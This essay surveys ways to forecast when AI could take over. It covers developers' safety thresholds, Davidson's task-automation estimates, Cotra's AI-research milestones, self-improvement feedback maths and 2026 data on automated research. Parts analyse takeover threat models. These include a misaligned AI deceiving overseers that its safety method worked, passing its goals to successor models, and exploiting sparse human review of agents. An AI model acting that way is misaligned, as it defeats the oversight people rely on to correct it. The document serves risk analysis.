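### Which abilities developers watch for

Governments and companies mostly track separate abilities rather than the ability to take over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control", a broader idea than takeover. Its definition, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), is that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. An AI that had spread to thousands of computers and that nobody could remove would fit this definition even if it had no influence over governments.

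*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), citing the International AI Safety Report, states that current systems are not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control. There is growing evidence that these systems have some of the relevant abilities, and in tests they sometimes use those abilities against their overseers. Both documents appeared before AISI announced the Zero Energy results in December 2026. Those results make it harder to argue that AIs are bad at breaking into well-protected networks, but they are not relevant to most of the other steps in a takeover.

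Many developers have published safety frameworks with tripwires like those Karnofsky describes. The International AI Safety Report notes that these frameworks differ in which risks they cover, how they define thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. Before a model is released, outsiders also have no established way to check the developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

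The 2025 versions of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks all had thresholds for help with biological or chemical weapons, and for AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had thresholds for hacking, which Anthropic listed as an ability to keep investigating. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the abilities it tracked, and in September Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. OpenAI was still studying self-replication and long-range autonomy and had not set full thresholds for them. The threshold most closely related to takeover was Google DeepMind's tentative one for models that reason well enough about their situation to get around basic oversight. All three companies revise these documents often.

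Most of these thresholds concern how much an AI would help a human do harm. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is dangerous if a terrorist uses it, but a misaligned AI can't do the physical work itself, so it would need to find a willing amateur or a laboratory it could control. A hacking threshold is more relevant because an AI can hack by itself, but that threshold measures whether the AI can break in, not whether it can keep what it gains. None of the 2025 frameworks had a threshold for strategic skill in benwr's sense. A company could have complied with all of them while putting an AI in charge of its budget, staff and long-term plans.

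Testing abilities one at a time can also miss how they combine. Suppose a takeover plan has four steps, each requiring a different ability, and an AI has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. Its chance of completing the plan is 0.5^4, or about 6%. Perfecting one ability only doubles that to 12.5%, but raising its chance at every step to 90% gives it a 66% chance of completing the plan. An AI could therefore become far more dangerous by improving steadily at everything, without a dramatic result on any single test.

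## The share of tasks that AI can automate

Some forecasters track how much of people's paid work AI could do, rather than testing abilities one at a time. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, developed one of the most detailed versions of this measure. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), he estimated how quickly AI would go from being able to do a fifth of this work to being able to do all of it. He also said roughly at what point in that transition he expected AI to become able to disempower humanity.

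### How Davidson counts tasks

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that the human brain does or that somebody could in principle do remotely. This covers far more than office work. A plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at a leak, choosing how to fix it and deciding from second to second what to do with the wrench, but not the physical effort.

He weights each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020. The full *Takeoff speeds report* gives the formula:

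weight of a task = total pay people earned while doing it ÷ total pay people earned.

Suppose an economy has only two workers, a lawyer paid $100 an hour and a clerk paid $20 an hour, who each work eight hours. The lawyer spends two of those hours proofreading, and the clerk spends four. Proofreading accounts for $280 of the $960 they earn, so its weight is 29%, although it takes up 37.5% of the hours. Fixing the weights at 2020 pay prevents a task from losing weight merely because AI has made it cheap.

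AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it "readily", meaning that organisations would profit from the engineering and reorganisation involved and could finish it within a year if they made it a priority. They don't need to have adopted the AI already. An AI that could run a hospital's admissions only after a decade of rebuilding the hospital's systems wouldn't count, because the work would take too long.

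Davidson also separates performing a task from automating it. Suppose people write a billion emails a day, and an AI can write them just as well, but the world has only enough computer chips for it to write a million a day. The AI can perform the task but can't automate it, because it can't replace everyone who does it. An x%-AI, as he defines it, could readily automate x% of cognitive tasks. He found that the distinction rarely changed his forecasts by more than a year, because he expected the world to have plenty of chips by then.

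He starts with 20%-AI. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to workers, so automating 20% of their work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. He admits the choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary, but AI might reach 5% through a single success such as driving, and by 50% it might already have transformed the economy.

The summary on Open Philanthropy's website lists several weaknesses of the measure. The share of tasks AI can do is hard to determine, and the economy has no fixed list of tasks because new ones keep appearing. The measure also leaves out what the AI costs to run, and whether AI can do one task may depend on whether it already does the tasks around it.

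### From 20% to 100%

Davidson treated the move from 20%-AI to 100%-AI as a distance to cover at a certain speed. He measured the distance in "effective compute", which is the computation used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His best guess was that 100%-AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20%-AI, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

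AI that can do all human cognitive work might need only about ten times as much training computation as AI that can do 20% of it. Chimpanzees probably couldn't do even 20% of this work, yet human brains are only about three times the size of theirs, and making an AI model three times larger takes about ten times as much training computation. But the gap could be larger, because AI is much better at some things than others, and its strengths might let it do 20% of the work long before it could do the rest. Davidson suggests that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, most of which was on farms, by methods that came nowhere near automating all of it.

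If effective compute in the largest training runs grew about threefold a year, it would take eight years to grow 10,000-fold. A fuller model, in which AI speeds up research and investment responds to AI's success, shortened that to five years. When Davidson ran the model many times with different assumptions, the median was about three years. The median was lower partly because the easier 100%-AI is to build, the less room there is for a large gap between it and less capable AI. He then used his judgement to adjust the results for factors the model left out, such as sudden jumps in ability and delays in putting AI to use.

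| Chance that the passage takes less than this long | Davidson's model | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

These estimates are from 2023 and assume that 100%-AI arrives by 2100. Davidson said his probabilities were still shifting and that new arguments could easily change them. He also raised a good objection to fast estimates, that AI took decades to go from amateur to champion level at chess and Go.

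Another researcher, with advice from Davidson, reworked the model around the start of 2025. *Takeoff speeds update* makes two main changes. First, it reflects that effective compute had been growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original interactive model. Second, the researcher guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which implied that 100%-AI would need about 5,000 times less effective compute than Davidson had assumed.

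With both changes, the expected date of full automation moved from about 2040 to about 2030. The time from 20% to 100% automation shortened much less, from about four years in the original settings to two or three. A simple calculation gives a similar answer: growth of 12-fold a year would cover a 10,000-fold gap in 3.7 years without any help from AI. The date is the weaker of the two results because it depends heavily on the 2.5% figure. The update describes anything from 1% to 10% as reasonable and admits that the figure is hard to support with data.

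### How much AI could do before it could take over

Davidson expected AI to be able to perform more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. By the time AI could automate everything, he thought it very likely could. He doesn't set out a full argument for these figures, but the reasoning behind them might go like this:

1. To disempower people, AIs would have to defeat opponents who can between them do every cognitive task.
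2. AIs that can't do most of those tasks would have weaknesses that people could exploit.
3. AIs that could replace all human cognitive work would have no such weaknesses, and would also outnumber their opponents or work much faster.
4. So the ability to take over probably arrives somewhere between the two, and nearer the top.

The third step is fairly strong, although it leaves out physical work, for which the AIs would need robots or human helpers. The second is much weaker, because armies regularly lose to opponents who lack most of the losing country's skills, since most of those skills don't affect the war. Davidson's model can't resolve this either. He lists "AI kills us all if it's not aligned" among the events that it cannot predict, so 60% and 85% are his own judgements rather than the model's results.

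If he is right, people would have some warning. If the transition took three years and the share rose evenly, AI would go from automating 20% of tasks to 60% in a year and a half, and would reach 85% in just under two and a half years. If the transition took three months, going from 20% to 60% would take about six weeks.

Davidson also gave about a 15% chance that, when AI became able to disempower humanity, it would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy, not counting its work on AI research. With half of a $100 trillion world economy going to workers, $3 trillion corresponds to about 6% of cognitive tasks.

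It could happen if AI improved very quickly, if businesses were slow to adopt it, or if developers used their best systems to build better ones instead of selling them. He didn't go above 15% because AI that could do only 6% of tasks would be far short of 60%. People would also be training AI to do valuable work and reorganising their businesses to use it, while he hoped nobody would be training it to take over the world and many would be trying to prevent that. Finally, he thought 100%-AI was unlikely before 2030, by which time ordinary uses of AI might already be worth more than $3 trillion a year.

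The two estimates don't conflict, because the 60% refers to what AI can do and the $3 trillion to what it contributes. AI might be able to do 70% of tasks while businesses used it for 5%. The later revision of Davidson's model also undermines his last reason. If full automation might come by 2030, businesses have fewer years to catch up in adopting AI, so the chance of a takeover before AI has had much economic effect should be somewhat higher than 15%. Davidson thought the 15% was the least reliable of his probabilities.

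### Why the same share can mean different things

An invented example shows how weakly the share of tasks that AI can automate is related to its ability to take over. Suppose all cognitive work falls into ten groups of tasks, each earning 10% of total pay, and AI masters them one group at a time. Suppose a takeover requires four of these groups, say hacking, persuasion, planning and engineering.

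If a takeover requires four of ten tasks, AI can take over once it can do the last of those four. The share of tasks it can do by then ranges from 40%, if it masters those four first, to 100%, if it masters one of them last. If every order is equally likely, the average is 88%, with a 7% chance that the share is 60% or less and a 40% chance that it is 100%.

People who work for the AI, knowingly or not, lower these figures. If it can hire people to do whichever one of the four it can't yet do, it needs to master only the other three.

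| Groups the AI can hire people for | Earliest share at which it can take over | Average | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 88% | 100% |
| One of the four | 30% | 66% | 90% |
| Two of the four | 20% | 44% | 80% |

The 88% is close to Davidson's 85%, but only because of the numbers chosen for the example. Real abilities don't arrive in random order, because developers train AI hardest on work that customers will buy. That might delay the skills a takeover needs, but hacking is close to ordinary programming, which AI became good at early.

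Equal weights are unrealistic too. Very few people earned a living in 2020 by breaking into computer networks or planning coups, so those tasks have hardly any weight in Davidson's measure. If the four groups together earned 1% of pay, AI could gain the ability to take over at any share from 1% to 100%. It could acquire the last missing skill without visibly changing the share.

The measure also doesn't capture improvement beyond the level of a human professional. Two generations of AI could each be able to do 60% of tasks, even if the first barely matched a competent hacker and the second was far better than any human hacker. The 60% would also cover all AI systems combined, so thousands of narrow programs that read X-rays, translate contracts and route deliveries might together reach it even if none of them could plan a takeover.

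### Why economic growth may come too late as a warning

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued against relying on GDP, which might seem a simpler guide than a list of tasks because output would probably grow faster if AI took over much of the world's work. The AI abilities that would speed up growth may differ from those that would put the future beyond human control, and each set would take effect after a delay. Anyone who expects faster growth and loss of control to come together has to show that the two sets of abilities are closely related and that the delays are similar.

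He gives several reasons why growth could lag behind. Speeding up the whole economy means designing and testing products, building factories and competing with established firms, which could take years. Wars and political struggles often end sooner. An AI also might not need to use force. If its developers' safety method had failed, it might only have to persuade the people in charge that the method had worked, which many respected humans would already be saying.

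An AI also has to be cheaper than ordinary workers to replace them, but one that secretly guided a political faction could be worth running at $1 million a day. Kokotajlo imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is worse than people at recognising and handling objects, but better at science and predicting what people will do, and clever enough to neutralise its opponents.

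The share of tasks also works poorly as a measure in this scenario. Hardly any job pays $10,000 an hour, so hardly any firm could profit by giving its work to such an AI, and the AI would count as able to automate almost nothing. Davidson thought such prices would be rare, because he estimated that renting the computing power of a human brain already cost only about $10 an hour. But he accepted that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive, with the price falling later. His measure could therefore miss the first few copies of a very capable system.

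Kokotajlo's historical example is European empire. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world economic growth really picked up only around 1850. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* replied that population figures suggest growth was already picking up by 1700, and that data for individual countries would be a better guide. Kokotajlo agreed that the most advanced countries would speed up first, but thought most of his argument applied to their GDP too. The example is good evidence that conquest doesn't require rapid growth, but weaker evidence about timing, since the Europeans took two centuries to reach their position in 1700.

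Kokotajlo thinks economic growth could speed up years before people lose control, years afterwards, or at about the same time, so he considers GDP a poor guide.

Davidson largely agrees, and calls economic measures lagging indicators of what AI can do. A shortage of buildings and machines can also hold output back. In his model, even unlimited cognitive work would raise output only about fourfold until people or AIs had added equipment or improved technology.

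He adds that a misaligned AI's effect on the world could grow in a single jump. If AI is aligned, he expects the share of tasks it can do to rise from 20% to 100% in about three years, but expects the share businesses use it for to take about ten years to rise from 20% to over 95%. Adoption would take longer because new technology spreads slowly, workers resist it, and people are wary of handing over decisions. These limits would restrain misaligned AIs only until they realised together that they could disempower humanity, and tried to.

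If AI could do 90% of tasks but businesses used it for only 10%, economic statistics would reflect the 10%, even just before a takeover. Slow adoption may still make people safer by keeping AIs away from power grids and armies, but it also makes the statistics more reassuring than they should be.

### Whether machines ever take over the last tasks

Davidson's scale ends at 100%, but AI might never reach it. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides jobs into very small tasks, such as reading the expression on a student's face, and ranks them by complexity, meaning how much computation a machine needs to do them. In the paper's model, machines can do every task up to some level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially.

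This approach partly addresses the problem that jobs keep changing, because on Korinek and Suh's view, new jobs mostly recombine old tasks. Writing instructions for AI systems is a new occupation, for example, but people were deciding what they wanted and judging whether a text was good long before AI existed. However, the tasks become too small to count in practice.

Whether automation is ever complete then depends on whether the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit. It might, because the brain's computing power is finite, and in that case machines will eventually pass the limit. If it has none, some tasks will always be left for people. Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" scenario has no limit. About 39% of tasks are unautomated at the start, counting everything that ordinary machines already do, and the remainder shrinks by 1% a year. After t years the unautomated share is

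0.392 × e^(−0.01t),

which takes 69 years to halve and never reaches zero. In their two AGI scenarios, which do have a limit, it reaches zero in 20 years or in 5.

The fourth scenario combines the two patterns. Machines quickly take over a large part of human work, but a long tail of tasks remains, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse at first, much as in the five-year scenario, and begin to recover around the ninth year. Someone living through the collapse could not tell from wages alone whether the remaining tasks would soon be automated or would stay with humans for generations.

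Davidson once gave more weight to the idea that the final 10% of tasks would hold AI back. He later came to think that AI able to do 90% of tasks would speed up AI research and attract so much investment that AI would soon be able to do the rest. Korinek and Suh's basic model leaves out this feedback, because the limit on what machines can do rises at a fixed rate regardless of what AI is doing. If the feedback made automation ten times faster in the business-as-usual scenario, the unautomated share would halve every seven years instead of every 69, and soon only a small share of tasks would remain.

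Which tasks remain for humans matters much more for takeover risk than how many. Korinek and Suh suggest that society may choose to keep priests, judges and lawmakers human even when machines could do their work. Such a rule restricts only what AIs are allowed to do, and a misaligned AI strong enough to take over would have little reason to respect it. If no AI could do the remaining tasks and every takeover required them, the share of tasks that AI can automate could stay at 95% for decades without a takeover becoming possible, as long as people refused to do those tasks for the AI.

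### What AI could automate in 2026

Davidson warned that nobody could directly measure the share of tasks AI can automate, and recent studies each capture only part of it. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests whether AI can complete 240 whole freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $600 each on average. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and count a project as automated if the AI's is at least as good.

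In October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 6 of 240 projects (2.5%). *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, reports success rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. (Early reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%.) The evaluators also gave the newer models better software for using tools and working through long jobs, which may explain part of the improvement.

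Fable 5 isn't a 15.8%-AI in Davidson's sense. The test covers only digital freelance work, which is a small part of paid work. It is harsher than his measure in one way, because an AI that does nine-tenths of a project well and botches the rest gets no credit. But it is also more lenient, because its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, as Brand and Burnham (2026) found when they reviewed it and two similar tests in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* An employee often has to find out what the task is, remember what a client wanted last year, and deal with colleagues who disagree. Brand and Burnham expect AIs that score higher to be more useful, but they don't think a high score would mean that AI could take over whole professions.

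Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) report a much larger figure in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*. They used several AI models to classify 23,850 combinations of task and activity across 923 American occupations, and concluded that 40.2% of working time goes on tasks within AI's current cognitive reach. They separately rated how hard it would be to use AI for each task and whether regulations stand in the way. For example, an AI might be able to judge from a photograph whether a wound is healing, but somebody still has to take off the bandage, and the law may require a nurse to sign the record.

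The 40.2% covers only the first of these three questions, so it is probably well above the share that AI could readily automate. It also depends on AI models' assessments of what AI can do, which the researchers checked against those of stronger models. The freelance test is better in that people looked at finished work. But its projects are all-or-nothing and come from one part of the economy, so Davidson's figure could fall outside the range from 15.8% to 40.2%.

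Both studies concern what AI is able to do, and neither counts the work that employers have actually handed over to it. That work can be roughly estimated with Davidson's conversion, in which automating 1% of tasks would add about $0.5 trillion a year to world output. When he wrote in 2023, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year, so AI had probably automated well under 1% of tasks. Sales are an imperfect guide, because a business may gain much more from an AI than it pays for it. Sales can also rise for years after AI stops improving, as more businesses adopt it, or barely rise while AI improves, if a developer keeps its best system for its own research.

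## Automating AI research and the production of AI

Davidson's measure treats all paid cognitive work alike, but two kinds of work deserve separate attention because AIs could use them to make more and better AIs. One is research that improves AI, and the other is production of the chips, factories and power plants that AI depends on. In 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed six milestones for these two sectors in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

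### Cotra's six milestones

Cotra asks what would happen to a sector if all the humans in it stopped working. In farming, output would fall to zero and everyone would starve. Tractors and combine harvesters do far more than medieval ploughs did, but they still need people to run them. Every other major sector has always depended on people in the same way.

A sector reaches adequacy when AIs and machines could produce anything at all in it without humans. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the humans would, and supremacy when removing the humans would increase output. Chess has already reached supremacy, because someone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would use computers alone. A human-computer team can still draw against a computer if the human adds nothing and lets the machine choose every move.

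The losses from removing humans and from removing machines need not add up to 100%, because each makes the other more useful. Farm output would fall by 100% without people and probably by well over 90% without machines. Suppose an AI company makes 100 units of progress a year. If it would make 2 units without its staff and 60 without its AIs, the AIs are adequate but far from parity. If it would make 50 without its staff and 40 without its AIs, the AIs have passed parity, though people may still be better at many important tasks. If it would make 110 without its staff, the AIs have reached supremacy.

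| Milestone | In AI research | In AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AIs alone could make some progress, however slow. Cotra expects this within a couple of years and would not be shocked if it had already happened. | AIs and robots alone could keep making and powering some chips. |
| Parity | Losing the AIs would slow research more than losing the researchers. She expects this about two years after adequacy. | Losing the AIs and robots would cut output more than losing the workers. |
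| Supremacy | Research would go faster without people. She expects this within a year of parity. | Chips, factories and power plants would multiply faster without people. |

Cotra thinks today's AIs fall just short of research adequacy. She expects that if AI agents replaced every human researcher, they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she isn't sure, since tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. No company would hand over its research when AIs could only barely do it, so AIs will probably reach adequacy without anyone noticing.

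She expects research supremacy to produce AIs that learn new skills from far less data than current systems need. They could then learn to operate robots, run mines and make chips, so reaching the production milestones would mainly require building enough machines and deploying AI widely enough.

Cotra thinks that by the time AI reaches production supremacy, humans would be worse than useless in any physical contest whose result an alien could judge, such as launching a rocket or blowing something up. In her view, every country would rely on a fully automated army, and taking over the world would be "trivial" for AIs that wanted to do it.

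That conclusion depends partly on a prediction that governments will automate their militaries. A country that kept human soldiers would be easy to defeat, so each would have a strong reason to automate, but countries might agree to keep people in control of some weapons. They might also have AIs with different goals restrain each other, which would help only if those AIs didn't coordinate. Even if Cotra is right, a milestone at which takeover is trivial comes well after takeover first becomes possible, so it would be a very late warning.

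### Why research might matter most

Skill at AI research matters for takeover mainly because an AI could use it to gain the skills it lacks, as it could with Bostrom's superpowers. Cotra estimates that at research parity, AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. If progress then sped up as much as she expects, AI could pass the thresholds for strategic skill, most cognitive tasks and takeover itself within a year or two.

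People would then have little time to respond to what they learned at each stage. Suppose a safety test takes six months to design and run. At the current pace, the model it was meant for might be one generation behind when the results came in. If research went six times faster, the results would arrive after as much progress as now takes three years.

Faster research would also widen the gaps between developers. If a company four months ahead of its rivals began doing research six times faster and they did not, it could use those four months to make what would previously have been two years of progress. A misaligned AI doing the research would also be helping to train and test its own successors. It could try to give them its goals, and fewer people would be in a position to notice.

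AI could also become dangerous without automating AI research or its own production. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents an argument for catastrophe that requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. A fast rise in these abilities would mainly mean that people had to act sooner.

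Automating research also would not necessarily produce AIs able to take over. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "narrow" abilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. AIs might become superhuman at making training code faster, where a computer can check each result in minutes, but learn little about running a company or outmanoeuvring a government. Progress could spill over into broad abilities, for instance if the AIs discovered how to learn from much less data. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about software engineering, suspected that AIs do well on some very long tasks partly because such tasks are easy to split up and delegate. A takeover would be hard to split up this way and impossible to practise.

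### When each improvement speeds up the next

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI ability driven by AI systems improving AI. This does not follow, because the difficulty of finding improvements might grow faster than the AIs' ability to find them.

Cunningham and colleagues state the condition in terms of algorithmic efficiency, A. If A doubles, developers need half as much computation to train an equally capable model. By one simple measure, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700.

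Let E be the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when A is 1% higher, with the number of researchers and computers held fixed. An A that is twice as large has to grow twice as fast to double again in the same time, so the dividing line is E = 1. If E stays constant,

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1 − E).

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take:

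| E | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.1 | 11.2 months | 10.4 months | 9.7 months |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

When E is above 1, progress accelerates without adding people or computers. If E stayed at 1.5, the formula would give infinitely many doublings within 41 months, but some limit would lower E long before then.

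Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement compares this to a nuclear reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces fewer than one new neutron on average and runs away if it produces more than one. A little extra uranium can move that average smoothly past one. The comparison is right about the threshold but may suggest too sudden a change in AI. With E at 1.1, the doublings shorten so slowly that the runaway would take about 15 years.

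AI raises E by helping with research. Without that help, E depends only on whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. In industries from farming to semiconductors it has been well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. AI adds a second loop, in which better algorithms make AIs more capable and more capable AIs find better algorithms:

E = a + (b × c).

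Here a is the effect of past discoveries on new ones, b is how much a 1% rise in AI ability speeds up the search for improvements, and c is how much a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds to AI ability. If a is 0.3, the feedback through AI, b times c, has to be more than 0.7.

Takeover risk depends more on how far and how quickly AI improves than on whether the acceleration could continue forever. Suppose that AIs able to take over need 16 times today's algorithmic efficiency, or four doublings. They would arrive in about two and a half years if E is 1.5, in four years if it is 1, and in a little over seven if it is 0.5. Developers would also add computers in the meantime, so the actual times would be shorter.

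### Limits from computers and experiments

If AI speeds up only part of AI research, the slower part limits overall progress. A commenter in *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* says that if AI gives little help with 1% of the work, progress can speed up at most 100-fold. If that part is 10%, the limit is tenfold. At Anthropic, human review of AI-written code has already become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. But even a tenfold speed-up would fit five years of progress into six months, so this limit is not very reassuring unless the slow part is large.

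The slow part could be large because AI research needs a lot of computation for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 10% of its 2024 research computation on the final training of its models and the rest on experiments. If a company went from 1,000 human researchers to a million AI researchers without buying more computers, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computation for experiments. Better researchers could choose their experiments more carefully, but nobody knows how far that would make up for running fewer. An attempt to estimate this from how companies responded to changing prices was inconclusive.

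Better algorithms may also need more computation to be useful. There is evidence that past improvements helped large training runs more than small ones. If that continues, a burst of AI research might produce ideas that developers could not exploit until they had built more data centres. But the pattern might instead have arisen because developers expected to have more computation every year, and so had little reason to look for methods that work well without it. AI researchers with a fixed supply of computation would have a strong reason to look for such methods.

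Progress might also come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AIs can improve only one of them. Even if they cut its cost to nothing, the total falls only from $100 million to $50 million. Progress then stalls until AIs learn to improve the other process too.

More money can relieve some of these limits, since better AIs earn more revenue, which pays for more computers. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. But this loop depends on factories and construction, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

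### The evidence in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. AI companies hold the most relevant data, but they have good reasons to present it carefully and little experience collecting it.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated, from what companies had published, that AI progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have needed to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. They put the actual gain at about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff have since reported that AI makes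 them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% a point, compounded.

The fourfold figure is probably too high because it comes from people judging their own productivity. But the 9% figure is an average, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. The 15% threshold is also uncertain because it depends on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. One estimate is that efficiency has grown tenfold a year. If that is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below 9%, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. If research effort has also grown faster than assumed, the threshold rises again. The conclusion that the loop is still too weak may well be right, but the gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

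Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's research AI does, on a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the task with no human involved. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

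This is fast growth, but the index does not show how much faster research has become. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be higher because AI helps with most of the rest, or lower if people spend much of the time they save checking its work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions two other weaknesses: there is no standard method for measuring automation, and using AI to evaluate AI-generated work risks error.

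The index doesn't establish research adequacy either. An AI that leads a quarter of the work under supervision might get stuck within days without its supervisors. But the same report gives some idea of how limited human review of AI agents already is. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Each week, automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 activity records for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of the most serious cases.

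OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In May, agents worked fewer total hours than OpenAI's research staff, but by mid-August the staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

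OpenAI's other figures suggest that its agents are well short of parity. In more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, a person had to step in at least once. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still chose what to work on and which results to pursue. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had many more computers than in 2025. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but admits that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist wants the industry to slow down.

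Humans may not stay better than AI at choosing what to work on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models.

Forecasters disagree about what comes next, partly because they forecast different things. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) uses the milestone of an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is Cotra's parity applied to one part of research. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In a 2025 study by METR, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with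 strong track records gave 8%. Their answers predate almost all of the evidence above.

### How developers define their thresholds

AI developers' safety frameworks set different thresholds for AI research. In Anthropic's 2025 policy, the lower threshold was an AI that could fully automate the work of a remote entry-level researcher, and the higher one was an AI that could dramatically accelerate the scaling of AI. Google DeepMind had one threshold for AI that had sped up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate, and another for AI that could replace any of its AI research teams at a similar cost.

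OpenAI's 2025 framework set its "High" level at AI that helped as much as giving every researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. The "Critical" level required either a superhuman AI research scientist or a speed-up, sustained for several months, that cut the time to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024.

A definition based on observed speed is easier to check than one based on what AIs could do if the staff left, but the evidence comes late. If progress is five times as fast, four months spent confirming it would bring as much progress as 20 months at the old pace. Definitions based on replacing people can miss a large speed-up that happens while people are still essential. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking this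 possibility. On Cotra's scale, most of the acceleration could come around parity, when losing the human researchers would still be a serious setback.

### AI that could survive without people

AIs would need electricity and working computers however capable they became, and people currently provide both. In *Self-sufficient AI*, an earlier post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) asks when AIs will no longer depend on people for these. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots, factories and power plants, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

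Just to keep running, the AIs would need robots to constantly repair power lines, cooling systems and buildings, and replace chips as they failed. To multiply, the AIs might at first rewrite their software so that more copies fit on the same computers, but eventually they would need more hardware. This would mean mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and building data centres and power plants. Over longer periods, they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran out, cope with their own pollution, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

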